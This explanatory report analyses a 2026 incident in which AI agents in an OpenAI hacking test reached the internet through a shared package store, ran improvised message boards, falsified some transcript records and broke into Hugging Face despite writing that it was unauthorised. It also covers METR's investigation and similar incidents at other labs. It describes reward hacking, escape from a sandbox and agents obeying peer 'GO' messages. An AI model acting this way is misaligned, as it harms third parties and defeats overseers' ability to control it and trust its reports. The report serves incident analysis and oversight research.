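xAI could look for the cause of Grok's posts in a few lines of its prompt, because those lines encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had no such lines to blame in July 2026. It had told a group of agents to attack one program through one specified vulnerability, as a test of hacking skill, in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents got out, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

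OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on the investigation.

### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. Agents still need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package store, a server that supplies copies of common programs. Agents on unrelated tasks used the same store, with a shared credential from OpenAI.

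On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. It could not reach the files, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. After long reasoning, the agent tried to reach the internet through the store. It failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a protein database, reasoned that some other agent might have a copy and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. The shared credential let them write to the store, so they didn't need to break into anything.

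The behaviour may have started before 8 May, the date that both CyberScoop's *OpenAI* and OpenAI's narrative give for the earliest relevant activity. The table of events at the end of OpenAI's report lists agents writing a file to the store on 20 April. OpenAI doesn't say what those agents were working on.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the board stayed open.

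On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced it to agents using the store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The agents kept the store so busy that it failed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. They took it offline, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and rebuilt the store, erasing the messages in the process. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

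On 8 July agents were back on the internet through other flaws in the rebuilt store, and they had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they used flaws in Hugging Face's software and login credentials that users had exposed online to gain control of parts of its live systems, including 41 servers on which they ran their own commands.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the intruder had touched its data. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only because agents had also attacked its network. That attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it set off an alarm on 19 July. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and its own inquiry had found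 the name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. These matches are much stronger evidence of who was responsible than anything published about who released the bad version of Cline. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

### Three warnings

By 27 June the responders knew that agents were passing messages and moving through the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why continuing seemed reasonable to the on-call staff, which a blameless postmortem would cover. One plausible reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so the staff may have seen an alarm about hacking as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI does note that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding can take several specialist teams.

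The response of 5 July was more thorough, but it dealt with the agents as a company would deal with any intruder. It closed the routes they had used without addressing why they had used them. Agents were on the internet again within three days.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says they "should" have. OpenAI therefore admits a lapse in the summary but only a missed opportunity in the report. It had legal reasons to choose its words carefully, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it two days before, as CyberScoop reported.

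OpenAI also calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably true, but detecting this incident is an easy test because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from it. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June this rule might have mattered more than a better monitor, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

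### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a target program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Within hours of setting up the new message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target.

The agents could have submitted the flag and passed. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents therefore spent days trying to learn how this nonexistent check worked, or how to fool it, and METR found that this was the main reason they attacked Hugging Face. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scoring was done.

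METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and list every motive they expressed. It listed getting information about the scorer, or access to it, for 97 agents, and finding a solution or records of other runs for 89. Asked to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since a record of another run might reveal both an answer and how it was scored.

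METR's account fits the evidence better than OpenAI's technical report, which emphasizes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". An agent that already has the flag and believes its task is impossible has little reason to look for solutions. OpenAI's own summary comes close to METR's view when it says that many agents continued the attack days after they had found the correct flag.

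Hiding the answers more carefully would probably not have stopped the attack. Telling the agents how OpenAI scored the test might have stopped it, but they would then have passed by submitting flags they had not earned. Their false belief about the scorer helps explain the break-in, but not their willingness to cheat.

Wanting to pass their own tests doesn't explain everything the agents did. METR found agents that risked failing their tasks, or agreed to fail them, so that other agents could learn about the scorer. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group.

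### Broken tasks and open doors

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks can't be solved through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct flag for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If even 30% of the tasks, about 269, can't be solved that way, models must have produced correct flags for at least 71 of them. Either the paper's estimate is too high or the models got those flags by some other route, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

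The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved (0.93/198 against 0.07/700). This is strong evidence that getting stuck drove agents to the board. It is weaker evidence that a task had to be broken to have this effect, because an agent can't easily tell an impossible task from a very hard one, and both keep it running longer, which gives it more time to find the board.

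Several of OpenAI's own choices then turned stuck agents into a group with internet access.

| Condition | How it contributed | Did the July break-in depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| One package store for all agents | Agents could notice one another and leave messages | Probably; the main message board was there |
| A shared credential for the store | It allowed the first notes in May | Not directly; OpenAI had removed it, and the July board worked without it |
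| Very large budgets for reasoning | Agents joined the board more often at higher reasoning effort | Probably; the attack took days of work |
| Production safeguards switched off | No filter blocked the hacking, and no second model reviewed risky commands | Probably; attacks on infrastructure fell sharply in later tests with production settings |
| No monitoring of reasoning in these tests | Nobody saw the agents planning the attack | Uncertain; staff had let an earlier alarm pass |

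OpenAI had a good reason to switch off one of these safeguards, the filter that blocks hacking, because a hacking test can't run with it on. That doesn't justify leaving the agents' reasoning unmonitored, since monitoring would not have stopped them from doing the task.

The later tests compared agents on ExploitGym with and without the software and system prompt that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI reports that with both in place, the tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x". The system prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, so the result suggests that a clear reminder works. But "can" may describe the best case, and OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested. It may not have been the model that led the attack, because OpenAI stopped running that one on 25 July.

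### What training had taught them

The agents in the attack ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on the research model.

The July runs were tests rather than training, so the agents must have already been willing to cheat when the runs began. In the "Lessons for Alignment" chapter of its report, OpenAI describes reviewing millions of past runs, including the agents' reasoning, to find where the behaviour came from.

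The first lesson concerns reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, using a tool that let it compare outputs. It used a flaw in the setup to access the original, copied it into its answer and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the interface offered no way to set the time. It searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward too. Most cheating was much milder, such as finding an answer on a public website, and OpenAI points out that clever shortcuts are sometimes what a user wants.

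The simplified learning rule from the Alibaba case shows why training on broken tasks reinforces cheating so strongly. The rule reinforces an action more the further its pass rate exceeds the overall pass rate. Suppose agents try a cheat in 2% of runs, and it works half the time. On an ordinary task that honest work passes 40% of the time, the overall pass rate is 40.2%, so the cheat's pass rate exceeds it by about 0.10. On a broken task, honest work never passes, so the overall rate is 1% and the difference is 0.49. The same cheat is therefore reinforced about five times as strongly, while an agent that correctly reports that the task is broken earns no reward. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

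OpenAI published a graph showing that its agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model. Alibaba's team published no such graph, so training is a much better supported cause here than in that case. However, the graph covers only part of one run, and the rise could partly reflect a model becoming more capable, or a batch of tasks with more faults in it.

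The second lesson is about persistence. OpenAI wants models that keep working on hard problems, and these agents rarely gave up. The longer they worked, the more often they turned to forbidden methods. OpenAI could train a model to give up sooner, but the model would then be less useful for the hard problems it was built to work on.

The third lesson is about communication between agents. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to one another through an official tool, and it believes this habit spread to situations where the tool was missing. An agent would leave a note, often just as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during the training run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

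The research model had also trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. When OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, it deleted the messages but left the model unchanged, and a new board appeared two days later. Something in the model or its circumstances was therefore enough to bring the behaviour back without the old messages. It could have been what the model had learned in May and June. But the agents also faced the same kind of broken task and shared the same kind of store, and METR's account of the agent that started the main board shows it discovering by trial and error, over several hours, that it could leave messages. To separate the effect of the earlier training from that of the circumstances, OpenAI would need to run a comparable model that had never trained with the channel open.

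The chapter's last lesson is that the safeguards in OpenAI's products would have detected the attack. It also reports that agents tried to falsify their records to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors see. But METR found false command results in some of the transcripts it received, so the two accounts conflict unless the graders and monitors used other records.

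### Which of the four explanations fits

A mistake is the easiest of the four to rule out as the main explanation. The instructions restricted each agent to one vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. METR found agents that wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also searched transcripts for agents that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and found none in those transcripts.

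These sentences are better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because the agents wrote them while deciding what to do, not in answer to an accusation. The agents also seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, so they had little reason to shape it for an audience.

Misconfiguration explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them broken tasks, a shared store and weak supervision. Several of these conditions were root causes, but none of them explains why an agent went past a limit it had recognised.

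The requests that agents sent one another are harder to classify. They resemble prompt injection, because they were text from outside the task and some agents obeyed them. In the clearest case, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, writing, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent continued: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" It may have believed that a peer could give permission, since OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings. If so, its decision was partly a mistake about who could authorize it.

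METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly took part. That figure alone does not show that such messages explain why so many joined, because these agents were a selected group. Most were stuck and already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 ever used the board and about 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 3.5% of all the agents took part.

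The timing also suggests that information mattered more than orders. Participation was around 20% until one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, then rose rapidly. In METR's sample of 100, only 25 cited an assignment from another agent as a reason for joining. Some agents read the same messages and refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical."

Injection-like influence therefore probably explains why some agents joined, and it may have overcome the doubts of agents that would otherwise have stopped. It can't explain how the attack started, because the agent that opened the main board was already looking for a way to cheat when it posted its first request for help, and no outside attacker had planted anything for it to read. This was misalignment, because agents recognised that the attack was unwanted and went ahead. OpenAI's poor configuration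 made it possible for the misaligned agents to do damage.

### A freak accident or a routine one

OpenAI eventually reached a similar conclusion. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has updated since July, the company writes that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and later understood that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. According to CyberScoop's summary, the technical report found a failure of alignment as much as one of security.

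OpenAI and its critics still disagree about how unusual the failure was. In its report, OpenAI calls it an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Critics answer that OpenAI treats a deep problem as a series of ordinary faults to patch. They argue that any large training programme will contain some broken tasks, that developers make models persistent on purpose, and that a model will still look for loopholes if developers fix them one at a time.

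How rare the combination was depends on whether its parts were independent. Suppose one task in ten is broken, one agent in ten works on for days, and one in ten finds messages from others. If these are unrelated, all three occur together in one run in a thousand. But if a broken task makes an agent keep working, and the extra work leads it to the messages, they could occur together in nearly one run in ten. OpenAI's own findings suggest such a chain, since the unsolved tasks dominated the board and agents joined it more often when they reasoned for longer. The critics are right on this point, and "outlier" is a poor description because the behavior began again two days after OpenAI had wiped the board.

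The critics' case is weaker if they mean that OpenAI plans only to patch loopholes. The company says it will also look for kinds of misalignment it has not seen before, test models it never intends to release, and set thresholds for stopping a training run. It put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it gathered evidence that models were behaving better. The critics' deeper worry is that penalising bad behaviour may teach a model to hide it, and the Hugging Face evidence does not settle whether it does.

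### Similar conduct elsewhere

If other companies' models behave the same way, OpenAI's particular setup can't be the whole explanation. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. METR adds that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and refers to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said incidents involving the institute and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, were separate from the one at Hugging Face.

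OpenAI's report supports only a much weaker comparison with Google. It states that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models, which would include Google's, but most reward hacking is very different from breaking into another company's servers.

At OpenAI on 19 July, agents running on a third model regained administrator rights over the package store by using material that earlier agents had left behind. This model was from the same family as the company's planned Astra model but had different later training. The repetition within OpenAI is limited evidence because it shows only that another model would use what it found, not that it would have started such an attack by itself.

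The reports from other companies are better evidence, because Anthropic and Meta presumably did not share OpenAI's package store or its training runs. They make it less likely that the open message board of May and June was necessary for this kind of behaviour, and they fit the idea that reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks teaches models to use whatever works. But the laboratories also test hacking skills in similar ways, telling a model to attack something and often removing the safeguards that would stop it. Similar tests could produce similar incidents even in models with different dispositions. Companies also had a new reason to search their old records after July, so a cluster of disclosures doesn't mean that incidents had become more common.

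To tell these explanations apart, the companies would have to publish how many test runs they searched, how many included an attack on an outside system, and whether the task in each could be solved. If nearly all the attacks came from impossible tasks, better tests would remove most of the danger. If agents also attacked outside systems when they could have solved the task honestly, the problem would lie much more in what training had taught them. OpenAI's figures give more support to the impossible-task explanation, but some model had already solved 7% of the tasks discussed on the company's message board.

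## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Much of the evidence that OpenAI's agents knew they were breaking the rules comes from transcripts that only OpenAI held. Outsiders would normally have had to rely on the company's account of them, but OpenAI let three people read them on its premises for six days in July and August 2026. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR.

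### Three visits

OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation would address seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

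The six days spanned three visits because the investigators kept finding that they had too little data. On the first visit, which began on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected and later about 200 more. The full copy of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day. METR then asked for a broader set of transcripts but offered to publish without them if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying the extra data would take a long time to assemble.

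On the second visit, the investigators measured how much of the activity was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They matched only three of the 15 to an agent. OpenAI searched more carefully and matched six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that METR had transcripts for roughly 30% of the activity.

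OpenAI invited the investigators back and on 15 August gave them a much fuller set of data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The additional data changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had altered some of the transcripts, although it had already searched the smaller set for deception.

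OpenAI had chosen the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. An investigator with only those transcripts could learn how the attacking agents reasoned, but not how many others had read the same messages and stayed out of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI instead searched for any agent that had touched the main message board.

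### Matching messages to agents

METR repeated its check on the fuller set, drawing another 100 messages and having AI agents search the transcripts for the exact step at which each was written. They found the step for 93 messages. For six more, they identified the agent that wrote the message but not the step, in some cases because the transcript broke off before that point. They could not trace the remaining message. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

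These figures are rough because they come from a sample of 100. One message was untraced, so the share from unknown agents could plausibly be as high as 5%. There were 93 exact matches, so coverage could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Even 86% is far better than 30%, and it is enough to support conclusions about what most of the agents were doing.

However, the check would miss any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board, because OpenAI found the later transcripts through that board and METR drew its sample from it. The earlier transcripts may include some such agents. METR also found agents exchanging files through outside services, though its scans suggested that this was a small part of their communication.

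METR also had trouble putting events in order because the transcripts did not record when each action took place. It looked for commands that happened to show an agent the current time, then estimated the times in between by counting steps. To test the method, it hid known times and tried to predict them. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Because the known times tend to cluster, the test provides little evidence of how accurate the method is over long stretches without any. Errors of a few minutes wouldn't affect METR's finding that participation rose quickly after one agent showed it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, but a claim about which of two agents had an idea first is much less secure.

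### Altered and missing records

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had altered the record of some commands or their results. METR describes every case it found as a small and obvious test. It argues that agents able to falsify a record without a trace would probably have left some half-successful attempts first, and it found none. The argument is reasonable, but METR's search missed some alterations it knew about from other evidence, including those by the agent that had started the main board, so the true number is probably higher than 96.

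Altered commands and results can mislead investigators about what an agent did. They do less harm to the finding of misalignment, which depends more on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. METR found no agent planning to falsify its reasoning, probably because the agents assumed that the scorer would not read it. Investigators can't count on that in future cases, because an agent that expects people to read its reasoning has a motive to make it look innocent.

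To confirm what the agents did, an investigator needs a record the agents could not change, such as Alibaba's firewall log. Hugging Face's logs are a partial check, since the agents controlled some of its systems. The copy of the message board is also slightly doubtful, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator rights over the package store that held the board. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages earlier, but it had no transcripts from 19 July, so it could not rule out later changes.

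Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's environment had crashed and restarted. A large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. METR did not closely study how the agents' runs ended, which could have shown what agents did when their time ran out. An agent that ended by reporting its task as impossible would seem less committed to cheating than one that submitted a flag it had not earned.

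### GPT-5.6 Sol as analyst

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A person would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, and about a century of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. METR therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack.

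For each search, the investigators described a type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and had the model look for it in every transcript. The model listed relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators checked what they could by hand. They ran twelve of these searches on the full set of transcripts, but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

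The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts could also be too charitable. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. One analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analyst, running on the same model, to review the case, but this moved the investigators further from the truth. The second analyst suggested that the first may have made the conduct sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

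METR found no sign that the analysts had lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. Carelessness, sympathy for the agents and deliberate protection of them could all produce the same misleading summary. An investigator can't easily tell which occurred without also investigating the analyst.

This weakness matters most for findings that something did not happen, which are much harder to check than findings about what an agent wrote. When an agent wrote that only the target server was authorised, a person can read the sentence and check its context. METR also reports that between three and six agents considered alerting a human to the misconduct and that none did, but one overlooked transcript could disprove the second claim.

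Investigators could measure the problem by planting transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and counting how many the analysts miss. They could also have another company's model read a sample, since it would make its own errors but be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that nobody could have done this investigation in the time available without AI.

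### The root cause beyond the agents' motives

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. This excluded the first message board in May and the renewed takeover of the package store on 19 July. The inquiry also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, although METR had included all three topics in its own published proposal for investigating such incidents. METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs.

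METR had relevant experience with at least one of the excluded topics. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Comparing the Hugging Face agents with those cases would have been a natural next step.

The investigators also could not question or rerun the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it. So METR could not test whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if someone had told them how the test was scored.

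| Part of the explanation | Who has examined it |
|---|---|
| Agents wanted to learn how the test was scored | METR, from transcripts, with little time to check the AI analysts' labels |
| Agents knew the attack was out of bounds | METR, from quoted reasoning and a search of 10 to 30 transcripts |
| Impossible tasks drove agents to cheat | METR and OpenAI |
| Training made the agents willing to cheat | OpenAI only |
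| Staff and safeguards failed to stop the attack | OpenAI only |

The search in the second row was small, so some agents may have mistakenly thought the attack was part of their task. If METR checked 30 transcripts and found no such agent, as many as 10% of the attacking agents, or about 70 of the 700, could still have made that mistake. With only 10 transcripts, the figure could be about 26%. Misalignment is still the best explanation for the attack as a whole, but it may not explain every agent's behavior.

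The bigger uncertainty is why the agents were willing to pass a limit they had recognised. OpenAI's explanation, that training had rewarded cheating and persistence, is plausible and comes with some data, but no outsider has checked it. OpenAI also removed from METR's report some details of how it had trained and used the research model, so readers have less information about the part of the explanation that most needs checking.

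### OpenAI's control over the inquiry

Critics argue that an inquiry on these terms was not independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, decided how long the investigators could stay and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR also needs the company's goodwill to be invited again. The critics say OpenAI gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. Some want a law requiring companies to admit investigators after serious incidents.

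METR concedes it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. But it stands by its conclusions, and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report acknowledges. Some of the cuts limit what readers can check for themselves. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR had to paraphrase others.

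METR believes the inquiry set an excellent precedent because OpenAI admitted outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions and kept adding data. The record of the three visits supports this. OpenAI could have stopped after the second visit, when METR was ready to publish with a warning about the gaps, but it supplied transcripts that revealed further misconduct. METR also published an account of the agents' main motive that differs from OpenAI's, which suggests that the company did not dictate the findings.

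The criticism of what METR could investigate is therefore stronger than the criticism of what it found. A company can limit the damage from an honest report by choosing which questions the report answers. OpenAI's questions were mostly about what the agents did and thought, and OpenAI left its decisions about training and supervision to its own report.

Two other METR projects show how much the terms can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's own risk report. The investigators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they considered most informative, saying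 it could help competing developers. METR was still allowed to publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the cuts mattered, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for an investigation of its own agents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

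Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, after AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

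This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, so the concerns about GPT-5.6 Sol apply here too.

Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, which they can agree to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That should let METR look for a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. Anthropic also promised that its employees could share confidential information with the investigators. METR did not appear to have published its findings by early December.

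Anthropic had offered a diagnosis before METR's inquiry. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes these incidents, and one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests, to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were a willingness to take harmful actions and "motivated reasoning", which usually means reasoning towards a conclusion one already prefers.

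Motivated reasoning would make these cases harder to classify than the one at Hugging Face. An agent that sincerely believed it was in a simulation made a mistake when it attacked a real system. If it saw signs that the system was real and then rationalized them away, its conduct is closer to misalignment. METR would need to compare what each agent saw with how it explained those signs away. It would also help to know whether the agents accepted evidence for stopping as readily as evidence for continuing.

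### Three dismissals at OpenAI

To learn why staff left an experiment running or which warnings they discussed, an investigator has to rely on employees who feel free to talk, because transcripts can't show this. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming. On 9 October, about six weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

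*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job.

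These accounts don't show whether the dismissals were justified. A company can have good reasons to withhold some information even from an evaluator it invited. It would help to know what the researchers sent, what the policy allowed, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar messages from other employees. It is also unclear whether the communications with METR concerned the Hugging Face inquiry, so the dismissals are not evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for helping with it.

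The dismissals could still make the next inquiry harder. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even an employee who believes OpenAI's account may now hesitate to answer an investigator's question, because it is unclear which helpful answers would breach policy. Etsy's blameless postmortems were meant to solve this problem. Anthropic's promise to let staff share confidential information with METR addresses it directly, provided employees know exactly what the promise covers before they speak.

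## The records an investigation needs and how well software reads them

An investigator can interview employees months after an incident, but by then the records of what an agent read and did may be gone. The PocketOS agent's reasoning, the messages between MJ Rathbun and its operator, and the transcript of Cline's assistant could each help settle an open question, but none is public. Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work out which records would test each one, so companies know what to keep.

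### From possible causes to records

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same from one job to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt and faults in the harness. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent did the job. It may overlook information, misunderstand what it reads, choose badly, or carry out its choice incorrectly. "Cognitive" here refers to observable behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

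System and contextual factors cause the cognitive error that leads directly to the damage.

Suppose a hotel manager asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings for the coming weekend. The agent looks up 60 bookings in the payment system and cancels all of them, although 41 of the guests had paid.

| Question | Record that would settle it | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the payment system list the 41 bookings as paid? | The payment system's own log | Contextual factor: the tool gave wrong information |
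| Did its whole reply reach the model? | The harness's log, compared with the text the model received | System factor: the harness cut off part of the reply |
| Had anyone changed the agent recently? | Change log and model version | System factor: an update introduced the fault |
| What did the manager ask for, and did any guest's note contain instructions? | The request and the booking records as the agent read them | Contextual factor: a vague request or a prompt injection |
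| Did the agent notice that the guests had paid? | Its reasoning, if the hotel kept it | Cognitive error, and which kind |
| Did it cancel the bookings it meant to cancel? | Its plan, compared with the command it sent | Cognitive error: it carried out its choice incorrectly |

The comparison in the second row takes little work and could rule out misalignment without the investigator reading any of the agent's reasoning. If the harness cut off the column showing payments, and the agent had no other way to learn who had paid, it can't have knowingly cancelled paid bookings. The comparison is possible only if the hotel logs each component separately, as Ezell and colleagues recommend. With only the model's transcript, an investigator would see a reply with no payment column and could easily assume that the payment system had sent nothing more.

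If the model did receive the column, its reasoning matters much more. The agent may have taken "authorised" to mean "not yet paid", which would be a mistake. Or it may have noted that the guests had paid and cancelled their bookings anyway to make room for a larger group. The framework classes both misreading what the user wants and putting the wrong goal first as decision-making errors, so it doesn't separate these cases. An investigator still has to ask whether the agent recognised that the manager wouldn't want the cancellations, and the written reasoning may not match what led to them.

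Ezell and colleagues also publish a table matching records to causes. It links user prompts and outside information to contextual factors, but it should link them to cognitive errors too. To tell whether the agent overlooked a payment, the hotel's investigator has to know whether the payment was in the text the agent received.

To rerun the incident, the investigator needs the transcript, the exact versions of the model, the harness and the tools, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. The hotel would also need a snapshot of its booking database from before the cancellations, since an agent that finds no weekend bookings has nothing to cancel. But if the developer has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI withdrew the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, nobody outside the company can repeat the run.

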